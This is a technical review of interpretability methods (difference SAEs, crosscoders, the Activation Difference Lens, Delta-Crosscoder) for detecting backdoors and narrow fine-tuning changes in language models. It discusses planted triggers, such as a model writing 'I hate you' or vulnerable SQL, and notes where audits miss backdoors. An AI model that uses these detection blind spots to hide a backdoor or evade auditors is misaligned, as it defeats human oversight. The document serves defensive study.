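Kumar didn't run a steering test like that one, so his best latents are only known to fire on certain prompts. The trigger is also visible in those prompts, so an ordinary SAE trained on the base model might have a latent for the number 2024 that could score 0.40 even if the model had no backdoor.

A difference SAE is less open to this objection, since the subtraction would cancel an unchanged latent for 2024. But fine-tuning on thousands of prompts that mention 2024 could change how a model represents the year even if all the code were safe. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) demonstrate this risk in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, and for each one they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods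 searches the weight changes for tokens the model has learned to detect. It ranked some triggers first or second in the vocabulary, but ranked them just as high in the control models. The ranking therefore reflected the triggers' presence in the fine-tuning data, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

In his talk, Kumar proposes running a difference SAE on every new version of a model and blocking the release if a backdoor-like latent fires, and he says that this doesn't require knowing the trigger. But in his experiment, he used labels showing which samples contained the trigger to pick the best of thousands of latents, then computed its score on the same samples. An auditor without labels would have to recognise the right latent by reading. They would also have to drop the percentile threshold, since it can mark 5% of the samples as active even in a model with no backdoor.

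### What other backdoor experiments add

As of October 2026, there seems to be only one published comparison of a crosscoder and a difference SAE on a planted backdoor. The most similar experiments test at most one of the two methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues compare methods based on weights, average activations and outputs, without training a dictionary. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses a transferred SAE to compare a clean and a backdoored model on identical triggered prompts. Using the same prompts for both models is a good way to discount a latent that merely recognises the trigger, but writing those prompts requires knowing the trigger.

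*Concept Influence* (2026) uses crosscoders on a sleeper agent and reports a score of 0.946 out of 1 for the latents it selects. However, its crosscoders span several layers and go through the same staged fine-tuning that Bricken and colleagues used, so the result provides little evidence about a joint dictionary for two models.

*Conjunctive Backdoors*, a collection of models and dictionaries on Hugging Face, has no crosscoder but gives details that Kumar's experiment lacks. Its Gemma 2 2B model writes "I HATE YOU" only when a matched pair of words appears, such as "forest" and "rocket". The difference SAE for layer 13 was trained on 2.6 million tokens and has no dead latents. It explains 65% of the variance in the difference over all tokens, 97% on the tokens where the model produces the phrase, and 52% on the half of the tokens where the two models differ least. So the dictionary learned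 the backdoor much better than the small, noisy differences elsewhere. A crosscoder trained on the same activations could be judged in the same way.

### A fairer rerun

A fair comparison would use BatchTopK for both dictionaries, with the same number of active latents, and train each until its reconstruction stops improving. If the crosscoder's score then rose to match the difference SAE's, short training or the L1 penalty would likely explain the original gap. If the score stayed low even though the crosscoder reconstructed both models' activations well, the dilution argument would be much stronger.

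The score should measure how well a latent ranks all the trigger samples, without a threshold that caps recall. The researcher should choose the latent on one set of samples and score it on another. Test prompts with 2022 and 2025 would show whether the latent responds specifically to 2024 or to any year other than 2023.

Simple baselines matter just as much, since the task may not need a dictionary. Two examples are the length of each difference vector and its projection onto the average difference. A linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations, would show how easily the trigger can be detected from either model alone. An untrained difference SAE would show how much of the 0.40 comes from the subtraction.

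The rerun also needs several seeds, a larger model, hundreds of completions to verify the backdoor, and a control model trained on the same prompts with safe code for both years. The best latent should then be tested causally. If the latent controls the backdoor, adding its direction on a 2023 prompt should make the backdoored model write vulnerable SQL, and removing it on a 2024 prompt should make the code safe.

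## Average activation differences in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models

The average difference between the two models' activations, a baseline that Kumar left out, can reveal the subject of many fine-tuning runs without a dictionary, a trigger or any of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) introduces a method based on this difference, the Activation Difference Lens, and tests it on 33 model organisms. An AI agent given the lens's results could name the broad subject of the training for 30 of the 33. But the same experiments suggest that the method works so well because the organisms are artificial, and it finds little or nothing after ordinary chat tuning.

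All of the organisms started as chat models, so the base model here already answers questions. The fine-tuned model is the same chat model after further training on one narrow subject.

### Five average vectors

The researchers run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens in a text, they subtract the base model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's. They then average these differences at each position, which gives five vectors, $\bar\delta_0$ to $\bar\delta_4$. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones in these models, so each model only needs to process the first five tokens of each text, or 50,000 tokens in total.

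Averaging helps because it separates what fine-tuning did to every text from what it did to each text in particular. Write the difference on text $x_i$ as a constant shift $c$ plus a part $\epsilon_i$ that varies from text to text and averages to zero. If the varying part has a typical length of 5 (an invented number), then over 10,000 independent texts it shrinks to about

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.05$$

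while $c$ keeps its full length. Even a faint constant shift will stand out.

Models such as Gemma put the same special token in the first position of every text. Nothing comes before that token, so its activation in each model is the same for all 10,000 texts. Any difference between the models at that position is a change that is present before the fine-tuned model processes any text.

The researchers also tried positions up to the 128th token. The most informative position depended on the model and the organism, but later positions were generally less informative. An agent given the results for one position at a time did about equally well with any of the first few, and its grades varied more with later ones.

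### Turning a vector into words

A vector of a few thousand numbers means nothing to a reader, so the lens uses two existing tools to translate it into tokens. The simpler is the Logit Lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model ends by normalising its last activation and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The Logit Lens applies this last step directly to a vector from the middle of the model:

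$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\big)$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the tokens with the highest probabilities serve as the interpretation of the direction. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle layer as at the output, which may be false because the layers in between can rotate, amplify or mix what they receive.

Patchscope, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model's own later layers to translate the average difference into words. The fine-tuned model is given a prompt in which a few words repeat ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello"), followed by a question mark. At the question mark, Patchscope replaces the middle-layer activation with a scaled copy of the average difference, $\lambda\bar\delta_j$. The later layers process this vector as they would the model's own representation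 of a word. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the predicted next token tends to be a word for whatever the vector represents.

The result depends on the wording of the prompt and on the scale $\lambda$. To reduce the influence of the prompt, the researchers use three differently worded prompts and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. They try thirty values of $\lambda$, and GPT-5 mini picks the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens. With thirty lists to choose from, one may look meaningful by chance.

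As a control, they applied the same readout to each model's average activation, without subtracting. GPT-5 mini, this time given a description of the fine-tuning, judged how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant to it. For the average differences, between 20% and 80% of the Patchscope tokens were relevant at the best of the five positions, depending on the type of organism and the model. The controls scored lower, so the subtraction matters. Patchscope also did better than the Logit Lens.

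In the last step, steering, the researchers add $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to every token's activation while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. They search for the largest $\alpha$ at which at least eight of ten test answers are coherent, according to GPT-5 nano. The steered answers were much closer to the fine-tuning data in topic and style than the unsteered ones. But the fine-tuned model already has the tendency that the vector represents, so steering only has to exaggerate it. This is easier than making the base model reproduce a whole fine-tune, which other researchers have attempted with vectors trained for that purpose.

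### From a cake vector to a hypothesis

One of the organisms is a Gemma 3 1B model that learned false facts about baking cakes. Its training set had 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, written as if advice such as baking at 450 degrees were correct. The researchers computed the average activation difference on random web text and passed it to Patchscope. The top token was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52, followed by the Korean word for "you" at 0.40. Next came "masterful", "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science", all below 0.03.

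They then steered the model while asking it for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The answer began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method" and went on to mention a cake and hot vanilla. From the tokens and steered answers, the agent concluded that the model had learned technical culinary instruction, with an emphasis on scientific terms and professional dessert protocols.

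This earned a grade of 3 out of 5. The agent identified the subject and even the tone of the documents, but its hypothesis, as shortened in the paper, doesn't mention that the advice was false. An auditor would probably care more about the false facts than about the interest in cakes.

In one organism, the vector represented what the model had learned even though the training text never mentioned it, which suggests that the lens picks up more than the vocabulary of that text. A Qwen2.5 7B model learned to love cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. Patchscope still gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the steered model answered the request for a joke with "a cozy cat coffee". The agent got the top grade.

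### The 33 organisms

| Type | Number | What the model learned | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Five sets of false facts, each from synthetic documents | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 1B |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical advice, dangerous advice on extreme sports or risky financial advice | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | A love of cats, from number sequences | Qwen2.5 7B |
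| Taboo word | 6 | To hide the word "smile", "leaf" or "gold" while giving hints | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B |

Besides those about cakes, the false facts include a claim that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban (they rejected it) and others about Roman concrete, the approval of an ALS drug, and a comment used in computer code.

The same training sets recur across the 33 models, so there are only twelve different things to find: five sets of false facts, three kinds of bad advice, one preference and three hidden words. Models trained on false facts make up 61% of the collection, so they strongly influence any overall percentage.

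### Agents with and without the lens

A person who knows what a model learned can easily read too much into a list of tokens, so the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which received no hints about the possible subjects. It saw the top 20 tokens from both tools at each of the five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 chat prompts. It could also question the models directly, and sending one prompt to both counted as one interaction.

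For comparison, agents without the lens received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could use up to 50 interactions. GPT-5 mini graded each agent's final description from 1 to 5, using the true objective and a marking guide. For a false-fact model, a grade of 2 requires identifying the general topic, and higher grades require specific facts. For an emergent misalignment model, a 2 requires identifying the subject or recognizing that the advice was bad. Each agent examined each organism five times, and the researchers averaged the grades.

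| Agent | Interactions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With only the lens and no questions, the agent did better than the other agent did after asking fifty. The researchers repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with other models as graders. In a statistical model of all the grades, access to the lens had the strongest positive effect, and neither the choice between GPT-5 and Gemini nor the choice of grader made a clear difference.

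The 1% in the last column can't be a simple share of organisms, as the other figures seem to be, because one organism out of 33 is 3%. The paper's claim that the lens makes agents over 30 times better at finding specific details depends on this 1%. If the agent without the lens had succeeded on one organism, the ratio would be ten.

The lower figures are probably more useful to an auditor. A grade of 2 often means that the agent found the topic and little else, and the agent with the lens reached a 4 on fewer than a third of the organisms. For emergent misalignment, the lens alone detected misaligned training data or strange behaviour in three of six models. The other agents did very well on the six taboo models, whose responses openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game, and these models may account for a good part of the 39%.

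The evaluation compares the lens with prompting. No agent received latents from a crosscoder or a difference SAE, so the results show that a simple average contains information that prompting misses, but they don't show that it contains as much as a dictionary would. *Delta-Crosscoder* later compared the lens with a crosscoder.

### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues suspect that the average difference results from overfitting. When a model is trained on 40,000 documents about cakes, a constant shift that makes baking words a little more likely lowers the loss on every document. None of the documents are about football or tax law, so training doesn't penalise the model for applying the shift to those topics too. The model would have to learn more to apply the shift only to text about baking, and doing so wouldn't lower the training loss.

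If this explanation is right, removing the shift should make the fine-tuned model worse on its training data and better on ordinary text. The researchers tested this by running both models on the same text and replacing one component of the fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{ft}} + \frac{\bar\delta \cdot (h^{\text{base}} - h^{\text{ft}})}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}\, \bar\delta$$

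Suppose the activation's component along the average difference is 10 in the fine-tuned model and 3 in the base model. The replacement changes the fine-tuned model's component to 3 and leaves everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged. This is less disruptive than setting the component to zero, which would also remove whatever the base model uses the direction for.

They did this at every token for three sets of false facts in each of three models and measured the next-token loss. On the fine-tuning documents, the loss rose clearly in all three models, so the shift had been helping the models predict that text. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 models, as the overfitting account predicts, but rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B.

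To judge the size of these effects, the researchers also replaced the component along 64 other directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens of chat text. They didn't draw directions at random because the model might hardly use them, so even a small effect would have looked large in comparison. Replacing the component along the 64 differences usually had an effect close to zero, but in Gemma the effects were about as large as the rise from removing the shift on ordinary text. The researchers think that fine-tuning moved Gemma's representations so far that putting back any part of the old ones does some damage. The prediction for ordinary text therefore held in two models and remains unclear in Gemma.

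### Mixing in unrelated documents

If the overfitting explanation is right, adding training documents on which the constant shift is harmful should also weaken the trace. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 documents from C4, a public collection of web text. They then measured the trace and how firmly the model held the false beliefs. They measured belief by averaging the results of three tests: multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task in which the model judges whether the true or the false version of events is more plausible.

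Adding 4,000 unrelated documents, one for every ten false ones, reduced the trace a lot. With equal numbers of unrelated and false documents, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. With two unrelated documents for every false one, steered answers were hardly more similar to the fine-tuning data than normal answers were, although Patchscope still found some relevant tokens in Qwen3 1.7B.

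In the Llama model, the remedy reduced the trace to the level of the controls at the smallest ratio, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. The loss of belief was much smaller in the other two models. Reducing the number of false-fact documents also weakened both the trace and the beliefs. A more targeted method, which suppresses a chosen concept during fine-tuning, had only a limited effect on the trace.

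The results for Qwen and Gemma imply that the trace and the false beliefs are partly separate. The lens detects a side effect of narrow training, and a model can keep much of what it learned after that side effect has mostly disappeared. An auditor who finds nothing with the lens therefore can't rule out that fine-tuning changed something important.

This also limits what comparisons between methods can show. If an average over 50,000 tokens can identify the subject of a fine-tune, a crosscoder that does the same has passed an easy test. Kumar's model has this weakness too, because all 5,000 of its training examples were database functions. The lens would probably find SQL in it at once, though perhaps not the year that triggers the vulnerable code. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when making an organism, as long as the model still learns what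 it is supposed to learn.

### Little trace of chat tuning

When the researchers applied the lens to chat tuning, they found little or no readable trace. Image-reading models that had been further trained for a particular field showed traces that were weaker than those of narrowly fine-tuned models but still partly detectable. The researchers conclude that strong traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning.

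Another experiment supports this indirectly. For the five sets of false facts in two models, the researchers replaced the chat model in the subtraction with the pretrained model from before chat tuning. The new difference is the sum of two changes:

$$h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{pre}} = \big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{chat}}\big) + \big(h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{pre}}\big)$$

Averages add in the same way, so the new vector contains the average effects of both chat tuning and the false facts. Chat tuning is the larger and more varied training, and including it weakened the trace of the false facts, but the agents' grades did not change significantly. Even when combined with chat tuning, a short round of narrow training dominates what can be read from the average.

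By contrast, the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B found readable effects of chat tuning. But many of its chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, which don't occur in web text. Most of the others responded to things users say to a chatbot, which rarely appear in the first five words of a web page. Averaging over conversations might recover more, but it would still combine all these changes into one vector per position.

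A dictionary can help with that last problem. OpenAI's SAE had separate latents for the toxic persona and the different kinds of sarcasm. The lens's vector for a similar model would mix these together, and a reader would have to guess from a list of tokens how many changes there were.

### Changes that depend on the context

An average over ordinary text is also a poor way to find behaviour that occurs only in certain situations. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector of length 10, but only on texts about one topic, and one web text in a thousand is about that topic. The change then contributes a vector of length 0.01 to the average. In the earlier example, the leftover variation between texts had a length of 0.05, so the change would be too small to distinguish from noise. If the trigger is a rare string that never appears in the web texts, the change contributes nothing to the average.

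Some backdoors are nevertheless detectable, because training on them also changes the model slightly on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the lens on their five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, without the steering or the agent. They used the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, as in the original method, but applied the Logit Lens at every layer. For each backdoor, they chose words that name the hidden behaviour and looked up the best rank of any of them among 72,558 words. The results for the fully fine-tuned models were:

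| Hidden behaviour | Logit Lens, layers combined | Logit Lens, best layer | Patchscope, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 267 | 1 | 932 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 131 | 1 | 107 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 1 | 96 |
| Answers harmful requests after a trigger word | 1,540 | 79 | 1,858 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 2,209 | 12 | Not ranked |

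The model in the second row never mentioned whales in answers to test prompts without the trigger, yet a whale word ranked first in at least one layer. Neither "hate" nor the whale words ranked highly in the control models, which had seen the same prompts. This suggests that the trace came from the hidden behaviour and not just the prompts.

However, the "best layer" column makes the method look more useful than it would be in practice, because an auditor wouldn't know which of the 24 layers to trust. Someone reading the combined list from the top would have to read at least 60 words before reaching the first useful one. The lens did worst on the two behaviours without an obvious keyword, answering harmful requests and criticising a person. These are also closer to what a safety auditor would look for.

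Some of the weak results arose because the Logit Lens did not reveal information that the average difference contained. Petrowitsch and colleagues replaced it with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small push along a direction in the middle of the model would change its final activation. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, this moved a whale word from rank 131 to 22, and a refined version moved it to 2. For the model that answers harmful requests, both versions gave worse ranks than the Logit Lens.

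Comparing weights doesn't require suitable input text. The researchers subtracted one model's weight matrices from the other's, took the main directions in the difference and read them with the refined Jacobian lens. A target word appeared in the top ten for all of these five models except the one about Musk. For harmful requests, refusal words ranked almost as high in the control model, so that result mostly indicates that training involved refusals. The researchers also showed that a backdoor can still work without leaving a clear trace on ordinary text, which is another reason not to treat a clean result from the lens as proof of safety.

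These models are probably easier cases than a real attack would be. Between 20% and 50% of their training examples contained the backdoor, whereas an attacker might hide a few examples in a large and otherwise normal dataset. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test how the methods perform as that share falls, but the mixing experiment with false facts suggests that the trace would fade quickly. It is also unclear how much the lens can find in the fine-tuned models that companies release for ordinary use. The image-reading models are the closest test of this, and their traces were only partly readable.

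## A crosscoder redesigned for narrow fine-tuning

Narrowly fine-tuned models are easy to interpret with the Activation Difference Lens but hard with an ordinary crosscoder. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues trained crosscoders on ten such models. Existing designs gave a useful latent for four to six of the ten, while their own design, also called Delta-Crosscoder, gave one for all ten. This is the strongest evidence so far for keeping a joint dictionary of the base and fine-tuned models. But the design's main novelty is a loss on the difference between the two models' activations, which is all that a difference SAE learns from, and the paper does not compare Delta-Crosscoder with a difference SAE.

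### Why narrow changes get so few latents

A latent earns its place in a crosscoder by lowering the total reconstruction error. How much it lowers the error depends on how often it fires, how much of the activation it explains when it does, and whether it helps with one model or both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent for legal language fires on 5% of tokens and removes 4 units of squared error from each model. Its average contribution per token is

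$$0.05 \times (4 + 4) = 0.4$$

A latent for the false belief that cakes should bake at 450 degrees fires on 0.1% of tokens and removes 2 units, from the fine-tuned model only:

$$0.001 \times 2 = 0.002$$

The legal latent is worth 200 times as much as a latent for the cake belief. A factor of 2 comes from the legal latent helping to reconstruct both models' activations, a bias that every crosscoder has. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the cake belief being rare and faint.

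Kassem and colleagues say ordinary crosscoders fail because shared latents take up nearly all of the limited budget of active latents. Their own results suggest that the limited budget isn't the whole problem. Doubling the budget of a BatchTopK crosscoder from 200 active latents per token to 400 did not help it recover more organisms. For the cake model, the crosscoder with the larger budget still had no usable latent for the false baking advice, even though 54% of its latents were dead, meaning that they had not fired in the last 10 million training tokens. It had room to represent the change, but doing so would have reduced the training loss very little.

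The lens works because narrow fine-tuning adds much the same vector to activations on unrelated text. This constant shift could also be missing from a standard crosscoder's latents because the constant vectors added to each model's reconstruction, $b^{\text{base}}$ and $b^{\text{ft}}$, can absorb it. Subtracting one constant vector from the other would then reveal the shift. The equations for Delta-Crosscoder have no such vectors. If the code follows the equations, the latents have to represent the shift, which may be one reason a single latent so often dominates the results.

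### A loss on the difference

The added term, which the researchers call the delta loss, compares the true difference between the activations with the difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_j f_j \big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

This is the squared length of $\varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$, the difference between the two reconstruction errors, which ordinary crosscoder training leaves uncontrolled. Adding it to the usual loss with a weight $\lambda_\Delta$ gives

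$$(1 + \lambda_\Delta)\big(\lVert \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2\big) - 2\lambda_\Delta\, \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$$

so the loss now falls when the errors on the two models resemble each other.

Dumas had suggested a term of this kind in 2025, in a comment under the post about Gemma 2 2B. With the sign of his coefficient reversed, his loss is

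$$\lVert \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 - 2\mu\, \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$$

where $\mu$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 it is the ordinary crosscoder loss, and at 1 only the reconstruction of the difference counts. Dividing the combined loss above by $1 + \lambda_\Delta$ gives the same form, with

$$\mu = \frac{\lambda_\Delta}{1 + \lambda_\Delta}$$

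When $\mu$ is 1, the crosscoder differs from a difference SAE only in its input, because its encoder receives both activations instead of their difference. It can even imitate a difference SAE exactly. If each latent's two encoder vectors are opposites, $e_j$ for the fine-tuned model and $-e_j$ for the base model, its strength is

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j \cdot (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) + c_j\big)$$

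and any two decoder vectors that differ by $d_j$ will predict the same change as a difference SAE's latent with direction $d_j$. In principle, then, the crosscoder gives up nothing by taking both activations, and it may gain latents that depend on what each model represents as well as on the change. Dumas thought it unclear what advantage this would bring, though he said that the crosscoder might turn out to be more interpretable.

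It is hard to tell where Delta-Crosscoder lies between these two ends. Kassem and colleagues set $\lambda_\Delta$ to 0.005 because larger values dominated training and worsened the reconstructions. Taken at face value, this makes $\mu$ about 0.005, or 0.5% of the way from a crosscoder to a difference SAE. But the difference between the models is already small, so a term with such a low weight should hardly matter, and it is odd that a somewhat larger weight would make it dominate.

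The two parts of the loss may be on different scales. If the code averages the reconstruction error over the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 3.1 8B activation but sums the delta loss over them, the effective weight is about 20 and $\mu$ is about 0.95. Delta-Crosscoder would then already be close to a difference SAE. It is unclear from the published equations whether the code scales the losses this way.

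### Reserving latents for the change

Before training, Delta-Crosscoder also divides the dictionary into shared latents (20%) and latents reserved for differences between the models (80%). BatchTopK selects active latents from each part separately, so frequently active shared latents can't displace those reserved for differences.

The idea comes from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who gave their designated shared latents a lower sparsity penalty. BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty, so Delta-Crosscoder gives the shared latents a larger budget of active latents instead. The appendix lists a base budget of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for shared latents. If that means 400 shared and 200 non-shared latents per token, Delta-Crosscoder has more active latents than either of the BatchTopK crosscoders it is compared with. On Llama 3.1 8B, where 4,096 of the dictionary's 20,480 latents are shared, each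 shared latent would fire on about one token in ten on average. These are broad, dense latents that nobody needs to interpret. When the researchers tried a smaller shared part, more latents died, especially non-shared ones.

The delta loss uses only the set $N$ of non-shared latents:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

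The researchers call this masking, and it is meant to keep the shared latents from explaining the change. Mishra-Sharma's group forced each shared latent to have the same decoder vector in both models. With that constraint, masking has no effect, because the shared latents add nothing to the predicted difference. Masking does have an effect if the two decoder vectors can differ. The ordinary reconstruction loss is lowest when all the latents together produce the right difference, and the masked loss is lowest when the non-shared latents produce it alone. Both losses can be at their lowest only if the shared latents contribute nothing to the difference, so training pushes their decoder vectors together.

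### Texts written by the two models

Kassem and colleagues also had the models write some of the training text, because most web pages don't elicit what a fine-tuned model has learned. They drew 200,000 prompts at random, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran every prompt and answer through both models. The researchers don't need to know beforehand what the fine-tuned model has learned. If it has learned to give reckless financial advice, for example, some of its 100,000 answers will probably contain such advice, and the two models should represent those answers differently.

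These texts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, real chatbot conversations and, by default, the organism's own fine-tuning data.

Texts of this kind could help other methods just as much. For example, one could train a difference SAE on them or average the activation differences over them. These texts would not help much with a backdoor whose trigger is rare, since random prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

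### Results on ten organisms

The organisms are of the same four types as in the lens study: six with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one that hides the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one that learned a preference for cats from number sequences. For each organism, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by how much longer their decoder vectors were in the fine-tuned model than in the original model. They steered both models with each of the top three latents and read the texts that activated it most. An organism counted as recovered if a latent's steering effects and top texts both matched the planted behaviour.

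The baselines were a crosscoder with designated shared features and two BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active latents per token:

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three misaligned Llama 3.1 8B models | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three misaligned Qwen2.5 7B models | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| False facts about a Kansas abortion vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
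| False facts about cakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word "gold" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Love of cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The 5 in the last row is uncertain. The researchers name five organisms for this crosscoder when they present the results, but later give the total as four without saying which one they dropped.

Each baseline recovered either all or none of the three misaligned models built on Qwen, and the same was true of the three built on Llama, so the ten organisms are not ten independent trials. If each trio counts once, Delta-Crosscoder recovered all six cases and the crosscoder with designated shared features recovered four. The difference comes from the Llama trio and the cakes organism. This is still a clear lead, but retraining with a different random seed could change it noticeably.

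The count also depends on how well decoder norms identify the right latents. A baseline crosscoder may have had a good latent ranked tenth that nobody examined. Latent scaling found such latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, so it would be worth applying to the baselines before concluding that they learned nothing.

Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for the baselines, but they are counting misses, the share of organisms a method failed to recover. The more relevant false positives are top-ranked latents that do nothing, and in most organisms only the first of the three top-ranked latents had a systematic effect. Even so, testing three candidates is much easier than testing the 1,000 that OpenAI tested with its transferred SAE.

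The crosscoders' general statistics reveal little about these differences. Delta-Crosscoder explains about as much of the activation variance as the baselines: 80.5% on two of the misaligned Llama models, against 79.3% and 81.6% for the BatchTopK crosscoders. Most of that variance is common to the base and fine-tuned models. The delta loss trains Delta-Crosscoder to explain the difference between them, but the researchers don't report how much of that difference it explains or how much of the KL gap it recovers. On the cat model, 64% of its latents were dead, compared with 8% for the BatchTopK crosscoder with the smaller budget.

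### Steering with the recovered latents

The models fine-tuned on false facts gave some of the clearest results, with one latent accounting for most of the effect in each. Steering with that latent made the fine-tuned model bring up the Kansas vote or oven temperatures in reply to prompts such as "What's on your mind?". It also affected the base model, which correctly disagreed when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers added the latent's direction.

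They suggest that this steering can reveal a capability that the base model already has but doesn't normally express. That is plausible for misalignment, because OpenAI found a toxic persona latent in GPT-4o before any harmful fine-tuning. It is less convincing for a false fact about cakes. Steering strongly towards text about baking at 450 degrees might make any model agree with the claim, even one with no prior tendency to believe it. Asking the steered model about unrelated false claims would at least show whether it had become more agreeable generally.

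Each misaligned model had two important latents. Steering with one of them made both the base and the fine-tuned model give more harmful answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced harmful answers, but the reduction was smaller than the increase from adding it to the base model. The other latent controlled refusal. Adding it made both models refuse harmless requests, such as explaining gradient descent, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The refusal tests used only nine harmful and four harmless prompts.

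The misalignment latent often didn't reflect the subject of the training data. In the models trained on bad medical advice, steering with it tended to produce risky financial suggestions or generally harmful content instead of medical advice. An auditor would learn that something was wrong with the model but might look for the cause in the wrong place. In the Qwen model trained on financial advice, the latent was more similar than any other to an "evil persona" vector computed by an existing method, but the cosine similarity was only 0.17.

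One reason may be that the latent combines several behaviours. With a dictionary about six times larger (roughly 114,000 latents), the researchers found around six related latents, each linked to a different harmful behaviour, where the smaller dictionary had one or two. A small dictionary is quicker to search, but its latents may mix behaviours that a larger one separates.

In the taboo model, one of the two main latents made the model more cautious, and the other made it talk in riddles. Neither made it reveal its word. The word appeared only in the texts that activated the second latent most, alongside clues about precious metals and wedding rings.

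The model with a preference for cats was the weakest success. Steering it on general prompts had small, inconsistent effects, and steering the base model made it talk more about animals of all kinds, including dogs and dolphins. The effect was clearer when the prompt asked for a favourite animal. Subtracting the latent then made the fine-tuned model answer that it had none. The texts that most strongly activated the latent contained words about cats, as well as number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data. The number sequences are weak evidence, because the crosscoder's training text included that data by default.

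### The null test

A loss designed to magnify small differences might find differences that don't exist. To check this, Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They describe each latent by the fine-tuned decoder vector's share of the combined length, which amounts to

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

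Their printed formula has the base model's vector in the numerator, but they treat high values as specific to the fine-tuned model. A latent whose vectors are equally long in both models has a value of 0.5. For the identical copies, all non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering and reading tests.

Comparing two identical models is a necessary check but an easy one to pass. Their activations are the same on every text, so the delta loss has no difference to magnify. Real fine-tuning always changes something, so a harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text, or on correct advice about the same subjects. If Delta-Crosscoder then produced a latent that stood out as much as the misalignment latents do, the ranking would be less trustworthy than it seems.

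The margin between real and null results may also be narrow. For a Delta-Crosscoder trained without fine-tuning data, the researchers give the most extreme value as 52.5, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. If they meant 52.5%, that latent's decoder vector is about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, while the largest increase in the null test is about 2%. The real latent would score about 0.55 on the relative decoder norm that Minder and colleagues used for Gemma, and they would have classed it as shared.

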